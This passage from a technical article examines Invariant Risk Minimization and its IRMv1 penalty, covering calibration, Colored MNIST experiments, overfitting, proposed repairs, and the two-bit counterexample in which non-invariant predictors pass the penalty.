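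The cube root comes partly from the variances chosen in this example. In the plane of a and b, the predictors with Gₑ = 0 form one ellipse per environment. Both ellipses pass through (0, 0) and (1, 0), and here they touch at those points instead of crossing, because the variances of X₁ and the label's noise change by the same factor between environments. A predictor can therefore move some distance along both ellipses with almost no increase in the penalty. If the ratio of the two variances differed between environments, the ellipses would cross, the penalty would grow with b², and the leftover weight would shrink in proportion to 1/λ, still without reaching zero.

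A theory published in August 2026 suggests that this leftover is typical. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, sort training penalties by how they behave when a model gives a feature very little weight. Consider a single feature with coefficient β. Let q be the average square of the feature and c its average product with the label. The IRMv1 penalty in one environment is then

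β² · (qβ − c)².

For small β this is about c²β², which has zero slope at β = 0, while the gain in accuracy from using the feature is proportional to β. So however large λ is, the gain exceeds the penalty when β is small enough. In the simplified model that Wang and colleagues analyze, penalties of this kind shrink a spurious feature's weight continuously but never remove it at a finite strength. Matching the features' average values across environments does remove it at a finite strength.

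They also predict that the higher powers of β can make the effect of λ irregular for IRM. In their experiments with a model with two layers of weights and with small nonlinear networks, the weight on the spurious feature did not always fall as λ rose. Although the datasets were artificial, this is a reason not to assume that a larger λ always means less reliance on spurious features.

### More than one minimum

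Least-squares regression on X₁ and X₂ has a single minimum, which gradient descent finds from any starting point. IRMv1 loses this property even with the same two weights. Its penalty is zero for "always predict 0" and for "predict X₁", but halfway between them, at a = ½ and b = 0, the derivatives are −2.5 and −5, so the penalty is 31.25. The penalty is therefore not convex, since a convex function can't be zero at two points and positive between them.

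Adding the risk doesn't fix this. At λ = 10,000, the objective has a global minimum of 12.1 at a = 0.966 and b = 0.143. It also has a local minimum of 29.8 near a = 0.26 and b = −0.11, where the model explains almost none of the variation in Y. Gradient descent that starts close to that point will stay there, because every small step away raises the objective.

With more inputs, each environment contributes an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and the linear invariant predictors lie where all the ellipsoids meet. Arjovsky and colleagues show a case in which this intersection consists of several separate pieces, one of them containing the zero predictor, and conclude that the result depends on where training starts. Replacing the nested problem with a single loss has made IRM easy to try, but it does not guarantee that training will find the right solution.

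### The penalty as a test of calibration

The penalty also has a statistical meaning that doesn't depend on linear models. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out positive. For a label that is 0 or 1, a network usually outputs a logit z, which the logistic function turns into a probability p. With cross-entropy as the loss, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is

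Gₑ = average of z · (p − Y) in environment e.

It is positive if the model is overconfident overall, with probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and negative if the model is underconfident.

Multiplying the logits by w is the same operation as temperature scaling, a common way to correct a trained model's confidence. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes this method as dividing all logits by one number T, chosen to maximize the likelihood of the observed labels, so w corresponds to 1/T. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore zero exactly when applying temperature scaling to each environment separately would leave the model unchanged in all of them.

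*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that shows why this is related to spurious features. A model assigns a group of patients a 90% probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95% are, so the model may be relying on something that varies between the hospitals. If the hospitals contribute equally many patients, the pooled rate is 90% and the model looks perfectly calibrated. IRMv1 still detects the difference. A probability of 90% corresponds to a logit of about 2.2, so if every patient received this score, the derivative would be +0.11 in the first hospital and −0.11 in the second, and no single rescaling could bring both to zero.

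For half the squared error, the derivative measures whether the predictions are too spread out or not spread out enough. In the two-input example, the pooled regression's predictions fit best when multiplied by 0.985 in one environment and 1.008 in the other. These factors differ from 1 by only about one percent, which helps explain why the IRMv1 penalty is so small at the pooled solution.

Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them. Conversely, any invariant classifier can be calibrated in every environment with one correction function shared across them. This result concerns calibration at every score, whereas IRMv1 checks only one average per environment, so overconfidence at some scores can offset underconfidence at others. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* traces this weakness to the restriction to linear classifiers,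 and Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, note that the penalty can be arbitrarily small for representations that are not invariant. Wald and colleagues propose CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments), which directly penalizes miscalibration in each environment.

The invariance that Yoshida and Naganuma measure is also looser in that a model can be overconfident by 10 percentage points in every environment and still count as invariant, because a given score means the same thing in each one. IRMv1 would penalize this model, since w = 1 would not be the best scalar. They tested the approximations on Colored MNIST, a task built from handwritten digits whose color predicts the label in training but misleads at test time. IRMv1 and the three other methods with a fixed classifier each had fairly similar calibration errors on familiar data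 and in the test environment, as one would hope from the theory. Across their datasets, a variant that penalizes the variance of the network's output had the most consistent calibration.

Calibration also gives a way to follow what the penalty does during training. The gradient of one environment's objective with respect to the network's parameters is

∇Rₑ + 2λGₑ∇Gₑ.

If the model is well calibrated on average in that environment, Gₑ is near zero and the environment contributes its ordinary training gradient. Otherwise the second term can dominate, and its direction depends on whether the model is over- or underconfident there. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) describes the effect as a reweighting of the ordinary gradient that changes during training. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that, for a single example under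 the logistic loss, the IRMv1 gradient is the ordinary gradient times a coefficient. When λ is large, this coefficient can turn negative, and training then raises the loss on that example. Training may alternate between raising and lowering the example's loss as its predicted probability changes.

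## Training a deep network with the penalty

Anyone who can train a network by gradient descent can add the IRMv1 penalty to its loss. This is IRM's main practical advantage over Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), which would have to test about 10²³⁶ subsets of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. IRM requires only a record of which environment each example came from, not a subset search or a causal graph.

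The penalty also responds gradually to the data. ICP accepts or rejects each subset of variables at a threshold, so a slight violation of its assumptions can change the answer completely. Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to return an approximately invariant predictor when the data are only approximately invariant. They compared the two methods on artificial data with 20 inputs, ten causes of the label and ten effects of it. In four of the eight set-ups they also mixed the inputs, so no subset of the observed variables was the right one. Overall, IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than ICP or ERM. ICP rejected most variables, which excluded the effects but also many of the causes.

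### One training step

Each step of IRMv1 starts with a batch of examples from each environment. The network computes a logit z for every example, and the program multiplies z by w = 1 to make the loss differentiable with respect to w. For each environment, the program estimates the penalty from the two halves of the batch and adds λ times the estimate to the average loss. It then sums the results over environments and differentiates the total with respect to the network's parameters.

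That last operation differentiates a derivative. Second derivatives are often expensive in deep networks, but here they are cheap, because w comes after the last layer. For a label that is 0 or 1, Gₑ is the average of z · (p − Y), which depends on the network only through its logits. In a batch of n examples, the signal that travels back from each logit into the network is

(1/n) · [ (p − Y) + 2λGₑ · ( (p − Y) + z · p(1 − p) ) ],

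with Gₑ estimated from the other half of the batch. ERM sends back only (1/n) · (p − Y). Both methods therefore need one forward and one backward pass through the network, and IRMv1 adds a few arithmetic operations per example.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a task they built to make ERM fail. Colored MNIST turns the handwritten digits into a two-class problem in three steps:

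- Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
- A random 25% of the labels are flipped, which gives the final label.
- Each image gets a color, red for label 1 and green for label 0, except that the color is flipped with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

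Because of the label noise, a classifier that identifies digits perfectly by shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. Color predicts the label correctly for 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments, but for only 10% of the test images. When shape and color disagree in training, color is more often correct, so using both gives no better training accuracy than the 85% average from color alone.

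The table gives the accuracy of small fully connected networks, averaged over ten runs. The grayscale model is an ERM network whose input images have no color.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM relied on color and did far worse than chance when the correlation between color and label reversed. Its training accuracy was also above the 85% that shape and color allow, so it must have memorized some of the noisy labels. IRM came within about six points of the grayscale model, even though nothing in its training identified color as the feature to ignore. Its test accuracy varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.4 for grayscale.

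The network trained with IRM was not perfectly invariant, since the share of images with label 1 still differed between environments for the most extreme logits. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few images with such logits to estimate the difference well. Kamath and colleagues, who analyzed a version of the task with one bit for shape and one for color, call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling".

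The task favors IRM because only the reliability of the color changes between environments. Even so, a rival method that matches the distribution of features separately for each label could in principle work equally well here, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, because the mix of digits and labels is the same in all three environments.

### When to turn the penalty up

IRMv1 needs a large λ on Colored MNIST. The best predictor that uses both shape and color has a summed training risk of 0.71 and a penalty of only 0.0067. The best predictor that uses shape alone has a summed training risk of 1.12, so it achieves a lower IRMv1 objective only when λ exceeds about 62.

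If a very large λ applies from the start, training can get stuck near a constant prediction. A network with random weights predicts a probability close to ½ for every input, and this constant prediction has zero penalty. The ideal shape-based predictor also has zero penalty, but training has to pass through weaker versions of it, which do have a penalty. At half the ideal logits, the model is underconfident and Gₑ is about −0.064. With λ = 1,000,000, this adds about 4,000 to the objective in each environment, while going from the constant prediction to the ideal predictor lowers the risk by only 0.13.

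The usual remedy is a warm-up period with a small penalty weight λ, in which the network learns useful features before λ is raised. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the schedule that later IRM methods inherited for Colored MNIST, with 190 warm-up epochs (passes through the data) out of 500 and a λ of 1,000,000 after the warm-up. With smaller batches, they found that 50 warm-up epochs out of 200 were enough.

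A warm-up can be too short or too long. In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained a network with ERM on Colored MNIST and found that it learned color first, then shape, and then began to memorize individual examples. If the warm-up ends before the network has learned shape, there is little for the penalty to preserve, and if it ends after the network has memorized the data, there may be nothing for the penalty to correct.

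The scale of the loss also matters. In their published sample program, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the error by 0.00001 rather than the penalty by 100,000. Both versions have the same minimum, but the second would make each gradient step 100,000 times larger at the same learning rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also warns that IRM can be sensitive to scaling, parameterization and optimization.

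Two proposals from 2022 address these difficulties. Jianyu Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou developed rich feature construction to give IRM training a better starting point. It trains a series of models, each required to do well on examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their features in one network before IRM training begins. Pareto IRM, by Chen and colleagues, treats the training loss and the invariance penalty as separate objectives. It adjusts the balance between them during training instead of fixing λ in advance, and looks for a solution where neither objective can improve without making the other worse.

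### Batch size

Early IRM experiments on Colored MNIST computed each gradient from all 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to escape poor local minima, because the gradient lacks the randomness of smaller batches. They retrained IRMv1 and six variants with batches of 1,024 images and measured average accuracy over 19 test environments, with color-flip probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95.

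IRMv1's average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.3%, and the gap between its best and worst environments fell from 3.4 to 2.0 points. All seven methods improved, and the difference between the best and worst methods shrank from 2.5 to 1.1 points. Techniques designed for training with large batches helped less.

The batch size may not explain the whole gain, because Zhang and colleagues tuned each method's penalty weight, warm-up and learning rate for the small batches but kept the original settings for the large ones. Even with small batches and tuned settings, the best method was more than four points below the grayscale model's 73.4%. The result still suggests that some published differences between IRM variants come from differences in training.

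### Choosing settings without the test environment

Training with IRM requires choosing the penalty weight, warm-up length, network size and learning rate. The usual method is to try several settings and keep the one that does best on held-out data. On Colored MNIST this would select against IRM, because color predicts the label better than digit shape does in held-out images from the training environments. A color-based model scores about 85% on these images, while the ideal invariant model scores 75%.

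Holding out a whole environment doesn't help here either. With only two training environments, this leaves IRM just one to train on and nothing to compare it with. Color also predicts the label well in the held-out environment. The approach is more promising with more environments. Arjovsky and colleagues used one of three training environments to choose λ in their experiments on artificial data.

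"Invariant Risk Minimization" doesn't say how the settings for Colored MNIST were chosen. If accuracy in the test environment guided the choice, the 66.9% accuracy there shows that good settings exist, but a user without test data might not find them. The user could instead measure the invariance penalty on held-out examples from the training environments, which would expose a model that had reached a low penalty only by memorizing its training examples. The user would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a lower penalty, which λ was supposed to settle.

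The ranking of methods can depend on the test environment. Zhang and colleagues found that in the usual one, where 90% of colors are flipped, IRM Games did best, followed by a variant called Fishr and then IRMv1. When fewer than 40% of colors were flipped, the order reversed. Averaged over all 19 environments, IRMv1 was slightly ahead of Fishr and about 1.6 points ahead of IRM Games. A method that does especially well when colors are reversed may have learned to use color in the opposite direction rather than to ignore it.

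### How a perfect fit removes the penalty

A large network can fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones, and the penalty then disappears. With half the squared error as the loss, Gₑ is the average of Φ(X) · (Φ(X) − Y), and a perfect fit makes every term zero. With cross-entropy, the logits z grow as the network fits the data, but each error p − Y shrinks exponentially. For a correctly classified example with a logit of 10, the product z · (p − Y) is below 0.0005 in absolute value.

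The original IRM constraint fails in the same way. The loss can't fall below zero, so if a predictor has zero loss in every training environment, no other classifier can do better in any of them. Lin and colleagues conclude that every such predictor solves the IRM problem, whether or not it uses spurious features. They show that Risk Extrapolation (REx), which penalizes differences in risk between environments, has the same problem, since the penalty is zero when all the risks are zero.

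Zero loss shows invariance only if it holds over the full distribution of every environment, not just the training set. That is impossible on Colored MNIST because a quarter of the labels are noise, so a network that reaches zero training loss must have memorized the noisy labels.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, work through a linear version. A model with more input features than training examples can reach zero loss by using all of the features. If the spurious and purely random features alone outnumber the examples, the model can reach zero loss without using any invariant feature, even if the environments are more varied.

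Lin and colleagues observed the effect by computing the penalty during ERM training without adding it to the loss. The penalty rose as the network learned to use color and later fell to zero, although changing the color could still alter the prediction for 60% to 70% of test images. It reached zero sooner in wider networks and with less data. When they trained with IRMv1 and similar penalties instead, the penalty also fell to zero, while 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on color.

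Test accuracy falls accordingly. Lin and colleagues reduced the training set of Colored MNIST while keeping the network the same size:

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| REx | 69.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 32.6% |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 60.0% |
| ERM without color | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

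With 5,000 images, IRMv1 is hardly better than ERM, although a network given no color information still reaches 64%. So the images contain enough information about shape, and the failure comes from the penalty.

Standard methods for reducing overfitting recover only part of the lost accuracy. With 10,000 images, Lin and colleagues raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 35.6% to 49.8% by increasing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) tenfold. Another tenfold increase left the network close to random guessing even on its training data. Stopping training early as well raised the best test accuracy to 50.7%.

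### Repairs for large networks

The simplest approach is to use a small model. *RELand* (2023), which estimates the risk of landmines, combines IRM with a compact network designed to avoid overfitting on a medium-sized dataset. It learns one selection of features for the whole network, whereas the model it builds on learns a separate selection for every decision step. But a network can also be too small. On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues found that IRMv1 scored 59.8% with 64 units per hidden layer, 68.5% with 160 and 60.2% with 640.

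**Sparse IRM** is an alternative that keeps a large network but gives each weight in the representation an on/off switch. To limit how many weights are on, training learns each switch's probability of being on and keeps the sum of these probabilities within a fixed budget. The idea is that memorizing the data takes many spurious and random features, which don't all fit within the budget, so the network has to use the invariant ones.

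With 640 units per layer, Sparse IRM reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for a network trained without color. The sparsity limit works only with the penalty, since a sparse network trained by ERM scored 23.5%. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second network to read the color from the learned features. It was correct for 89% of test images with IRMv1's features and for 50%, the rate of chance, with Sparse IRM's.

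*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, for a linear model, its method finds the invariant features if the limit on how many features the model may use equals the number of invariant ones. Nobody knows that number in practice, but the paper reports that the results aren't sensitive to the chosen limit. The abstract of *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025) claims the "first correct non-asymptotic analysis" of Sparse IRM, which implies that the earlier proof had a flaw.

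**Bayesian IRM**, Lin and colleagues' method, changes the penalty instead. It replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers, which stays wide when the data leave the right classifier uncertain. The method fits one distribution to the pooled data and another to each environment's data. The penalty measures how much better an environment's own distribution predicts its data than the pooled distribution does. Because the penalty averages over many plausible classifiers, a perfect fit by one of them has less influence on it.

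To save time, the method computes each environment's distribution with a single gradient step from the shared one. It uses the same random draws for both distributions, so most of the sampling noise cancels. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for a small network but only 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18, an image network with more than ten million parameters, because only the last layer needs a distribution.

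**IRM Games** returns to the original constraint and uses the average of one classifier per environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) treats the environments as players that take turns adjusting their classifiers to lower their own risk. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its risk by changing its classifier alone. If the set of possible classifiers is closed under addition and scaling, a player can move the average to any classifier in the set. The average must therefore be optimal for every player at equilibrium, which is the IRM constraint.

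Ahuja and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, Φ can pass on its input unchanged. One condition is that Φ loses no information, so on Colored MNIST Φ cannot discard color. No unrestricted classifier that sees both shape and color is optimal in both of that dataset's training environments, so a game on the unchanged images has no equilibrium.

In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, IRM Games scored 55.7% on Colored Object, where the background color misleads a model about the object, while IRMv1 scored 71.4%. Zhang and colleagues modified the game to produce a single classifier. Their version, BLOC-IRM, takes one gradient step for each environment's classifier, averages the resulting classifiers, and then updates Φ with a penalty on each environment's gradient at that average. It had the highest average accuracy on all seven of their datasets, but it beat ERM by one point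 or less on the three made of real photographs without artificial cues.

The same study makes the gains from Bayesian and Sparse IRM look less certain. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained over IRMv1 with ResNet-18, first in the paper that introduced the method and then in the later comparison. CifarMnist pairs a photograph with a digit that serves as the misleading cue.

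| Method | Colored Object, original paper | Colored Object, Zhang and colleagues | CifarMnist, original paper | CifarMnist, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRM | 6.7 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Sparse IRM | 14.9 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 0.7 |

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The original papers tested on one environment with a reversed cue, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over 19. They also had to write their own version of Sparse IRM because its code was not public. Still, in their runs IRMv1's accuracy on Colored Object varied by only about four points across the 19 environments, so it had little dependence on the background left to remove. The repairs probably matter most when overfitting is severe. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all methods lost accuracy on Colored MNIST when the hidden layers had more than 390 units, and that Bayesian IRM, Sparse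 IRM and BLOC-IRM held up best at about 800 units and above.

More recent work has continued to change the penalty or add to the environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Is a Total Variation Model*, Lai and Wang (2024) interpret the penalty as total variation, which measures how much a function changes and is also used to remove noise from images. They propose a version that uses absolute instead of squared changes and report competitive results on several benchmarks.

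*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* attributes IRMv1's overfitting partly to the small number of training environments, so it extrapolates the penalty beyond the observed distributions to imitate a more varied set. *diffIRM* (2025), a method for forecasting over space and time, generates new environments by altering the changeable part of the input to make the model's errors as large as possible. Its penalty is the difference in loss between the shared predictor and a predictor fitted to each generated environment alone. This penalty avoids IRMv1's gradient, but it is still zero if both predictors fit their data perfectly, so it can protect against memorization only if the generated environments are hard to fit.

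## Non-invariant predictors that pass the penalty

IRMv1's penalty can be zero for a predictor that relies on a spurious feature, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. This happens because IRMv1 replaces an unrestricted classifier with a single number to make the method trainable.

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that this step admits some non-invariant predictors. For example, "always predict 0" is not invariant if the average label is nonzero and differs between environments, but its penalty is zero because multiplying 0 by any number still gives 0. They expected the risk term to rule out this predictor, and left open whether minimizing both terms together could still produce a non-invariant one. Kamath and colleagues found such a case in a miniature version of Colored MNIST.

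### Colored MNIST reduced to two bits

The miniature replaces each image with two bits, X₁ for the digit's shape and X₂ for its color. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each bit is a copy of Y, flipped with probability α for X₁ and β for X₂. An environment is a pair (α, β). Only β changes between environments, so shape is the invariant feature and color is the spurious one. The loss is half the squared error.

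Full IRM, with unrestricted classifiers, handles this problem correctly. A representation can only sort the four possible inputs into groups, and each group must have the same average label in every environment. Kamath and colleagues checked every possible group and found that three representations pass: one keeps the shape, one keeps nothing, and one keeps only whether shape and color agree. The last two carry no information about the label, so the best prediction from either is always 0. Full IRM's solution is therefore the best prediction from shape, (1 − 2α)X₁.

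Linear IRM requires only that the derivative Gₑ be zero in every environment, and IRMv1 approaches it as λ grows. Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, which are the correlations of shape and color with the label. For the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂,

Gₑ = w₁² + w₂² − a·w₁ + b·w₂(2a·w₁ − 1).

Only b differs between environments. If Gₑ is zero for two values of b, then w₂(2a·w₁ − 1) must be zero, and so must the rest of the expression. Setting w₂ = 0 gives w₁ = 0 or w₁ = a, the two predictors that full IRM allows. But the bracket can be zero instead, which gives

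w₁ = 1/(2a), w₂ = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²)).

These two extra predictors use color. Bottou derived the formula after seeing an early version of the paper. The formula has a real solution with nonzero w₂ only if a² is greater than ½, meaning α is below 14.64% or above 85.36%.

### One case that works and one that fails

The first pair of training environments, (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), has the same error rates as the original Colored MNIST. At α = 0.25 the extra predictors do not exist, so linear IRM returns 0.5X₁, as full IRM does. ERM relies on the color, so in a test environment with β = 0.9 it is wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985. The invariant predictor has a loss of 0.375, and always predicting 0 gives a loss of 0.5. The label noise in Colored MNIST is therefore high enough that the flaw in linear IRM does not appear.

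The second pair is (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). Here a = 0.8, and full IRM predicts 0.8X₁. Linear IRM picks w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = 0.331. When the shape indicates +1, this predictor outputs 0.9557 if the color agrees and 0.2943 if it does not. (When the shape indicates −1, the outputs have the opposite sign.)

A hand calculation confirms that the predictor passes. Gₑ is the average of output × (output − label). By symmetry, we only need to consider the inputs whose shape indicates +1.

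| | Shape and color agree | Shape and color disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the predictor | 0.9557 | 0.2943 |
| Share of inputs, β = 0.2 | 74% | 26% |
| Average label, β = 0.2 | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| Contribution to Gₑ, β = 0.2 | +0.0069 | −0.0069 |
| Share of inputs, β = 0.25 | 70% | 30% |
| Average label, β = 0.25 | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| Contribution to Gₑ, β = 0.25 | +0.0182 | −0.0182 |

The predictor is overconfident when shape and color agree and underconfident when they disagree, and in each environment the two errors cancel exactly. It is not invariant, because when it outputs 0.9557, the average label is 0.946 in one environment and 0.929 in the other.

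*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* explains why the cancellation is possible. Full IRM requires the average label at each output to equal that output in every environment, so the environments must agree on the average label. Linear IRM only requires the average of output × label to equal the average of output². Both averages depend on the environment, so a predictor can meet this condition in every environment even if the average label at a given output differs between them. In this example, both averages are 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second.

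The next table gives the losses in training and in a test environment, (0.1, 0.9), where the color is usually wrong.

| Predictor | Training, β = 0.2 | Training, β = 0.25 | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the predictor they list gives 0.30, which doesn't change the ranking. Linear IRM does worse than ERM because it puts more weight on color (0.331 against 0.246). Raising λ moves IRMv1 smoothly from the ERM solution to the linear IRM one, so in this example a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature.

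In the two-bit model, the false predictor would mislead a user who acts on its probabilities, but not one who needs only the most likely class. ERM, full IRM and linear IRM all predict the class that the shape indicates, so all three are right 90% of the time in every environment. The false predictor has this accuracy at any α below 14.64%, because its weight on color is always smaller than its weight on shape.

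### Why more environments of the same kind do not help

Gₑ is a straight-line function of b, so if it is zero at two values of b, it is zero at all of them. A non-invariant predictor that passes in two environments with the same α but different b therefore passes in every environment with that α, and adding more of these environments can't rule it out.

The risk term therefore determines whether linear IRM picks the false predictor or the right one. The right predictor has a loss of 0.18 in every environment, while the false predictor's loss rises with β and reaches 0.18 at β ≈ 0.288. Linear IRM picks the false predictor whenever the average β in training is below that value. Adding the environment (0.1, 0.5) to the original two would raise the average to about 0.317, so linear IRM would pick the right predictor. The penalty would not contribute to this change, since it would still be zero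 for both predictors. If the average β exceeds about 0.712, linear IRM picks the other false predictor, which uses color in reverse.

Comparing the two risks for other values of α shows that linear IRM selects the false predictor when the average b exceeds a√(2a² − 1). This means color must be wrong less than about three times as often as shape. If shape is wrong 10% of the time, color must be wrong under 28.8% of the time. If shape is almost perfect, color must be almost perfect too. For example, when shape is wrong 1% of the time, color must be wrong under 3% of the time.

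The flaw occurs with the logistic loss as well as with squared error. For training environments (0.05, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.2), Kamath and colleagues found a predictor that passes the penalty with a logit of 4.98 or 0.90, depending on color. The invariant predictor has a logit of 2.94 for both colors. With the logistic loss, the failure occurs when α is below about 7.7%.

### The same failure in neural networks

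A network trained on real images may behave differently, because it doesn't recognize digits perfectly and may not reach the global minimum. Kamath and colleagues therefore used squared-error loss to train networks on Colored MNIST images with the error rates from both cases.

Kamath and colleagues also changed how the settings were chosen. They report that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 on Colored MNIST and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy over the training and test environments. The published result was therefore tuned on the test environment, which favored IRMv1 over ERM. Kamath and colleagues instead compared the full spread of results from 100 random settings.

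With the original error rates, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, although the network with the lowest training objective did notably worse than always predicting 0. With the second set, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and for each method the network with the lowest training objective did about as badly as always predicting 0.

The two-bit model predicts that IRMv1 does worse than ERM, but it did not, so the replication is only partial. One likely reason is that the network had to extract shape and color from the same pixels. The failure became more apparent when Kamath and colleagues gave the network separate branches for a grayscale digit and a color. It was clearest when they made color the invariant feature instead of shape, because a network can read color without error. The failure was generally harder to see with the logistic loss.

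### Small sampling errors can leave only the zero predictor

So far the probabilities have been exact. A real dataset gives only estimates, and an exact constraint reacts badly to small errors in them. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments for which linear IRM works:

(0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2), (0.25, 0.3).

They then changed the probabilities slightly to imitate a finite sample:

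(0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195), (0.251, 0.302).

The largest change is half a percentage point, about the standard error of α in a sample of 7,500 examples. The best prediction from shape alone is now 0.51X₁ in one environment, 0.49X₁ in another and 0.498X₁ in the third. No single coefficient is exactly right in all three, and adding a little weight on color cannot correct for the differences. Only the predictor that always outputs 0 still satisfies the constraint.

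With only the first two altered environments, a nonzero solution still exists, but its weights on shape and color change substantially, from 0.5 and 0 to about 0.40 and −0.08. Adding the third environment removes this solution, even though an extra environment should provide more information about what is invariant.

Full IRM is at least as fragile. In a finite sample, almost every group of inputs has a slightly different average label in each environment, so there is usually no invariant predictor.

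IRMv1 is less strict, because a finite λ allows small violations. On the altered environments, the predictor 0.5X₁ has a summed penalty of 0.000051, and its summed risk is about 0.374 below that of the zero predictor. The zero predictor therefore has the lower objective only when λ exceeds roughly 7,300, and some other predictor may still beat it at a slightly larger λ. In the simulation by Kamath and colleagues, IRMv1 gave similar results on the exact and the altered environments while λ was small, then jumped to the zero predictor on the altered ones as λ grew.

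This makes λ hard to set. It sometimes has to be very large to remove most of the weight on a spurious feature, but sampling error is a reason to avoid such large values. In principle, λ could grow with the size of the dataset at a suitable rate. Kamath and colleagues also suggest relaxing full IRM so that the shared classifier only has to come within a small margin of the best one in each environment. They knew of no practical way to train with that condition.

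### Penalties that test more than one number

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains why the gradient penalty does not extend easily to nonlinear classifiers, although allowing them again would be the natural repair. A zero gradient guarantees an optimal classifier only if the risk is convex in the classifier's weights. The risk is generally not convex for a nonlinear classifier such as a small network, so a zero gradient may indicate only a saddle point. The text calls the problem of enforcing invariance for such classifiers "completely open".

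One compromise is to use a classifier that combines a few fixed functions of the prediction, which keeps the risk convex. In the two-bit model, the prediction h and its cube h³ would be enough to remove the false predictors. The false predictors' errors at 0.9557 and 0.2943 cancel when weighted by h, but they cannot also cancel when weighted by h³. A network's output takes far more than two values, so its errors can cancel in many more ways. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* shows that the flaw persists for finite combinations of nonlinear functions in general.

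IRM Games already allows nonlinear classifiers, but it did no better than IRMv1 on average in the Colored MNIST comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

CLOvE, the calibration penalty of Wald and colleagues, takes pairs of examples from the same environment, multiplies their calibration errors and weights the product by how similar their confidence scores are. Because of this weighting, overconfidence at one score can't fully offset underconfidence at a distant one, and the penalty is zero only if the model is calibrated at every score. In the two-bit case where IRM's penalty fails, only the invariant predictor and the constant one pass this penalty.

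Their network experiments support this when the invariant feature is easy to read. In one test, color predicted the wrong label 5% of the time in every environment, while the digit did so 10% or 20% of the time in training and 90% at test time. Most networks trained with CLOvE came close to the loss of the best invariant classifier. IRMv1's results varied more, and its network with the lowest training objective had about the same test loss as the false predictor. When the digit was the invariant feature instead, CLOvE did poorly too, because the network's error rate in reading digits was close to the 5% label noise. On the original Colored MNIST, both methods produced some nearly invariant models and IRMv1 produced more of them, but Wald and colleagues had not carefully tuned CLOvE's settings.

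Calibration may be more useful for choosing between trained models. Across networks trained on Colored MNIST by ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE, calibration error on held-out training-environment data correlated with test accuracy at −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Selecting the best-calibrated model among those with adequate held-out accuracy gave about 65% accuracy in the test environment, while selecting on held-out accuracy alone gave 11%. But test accuracy dropped sharply when the required held-out accuracy was set above 75%. This threshold is the accuracy of the ideal invariant model, which is unknown outside artificial tasks.

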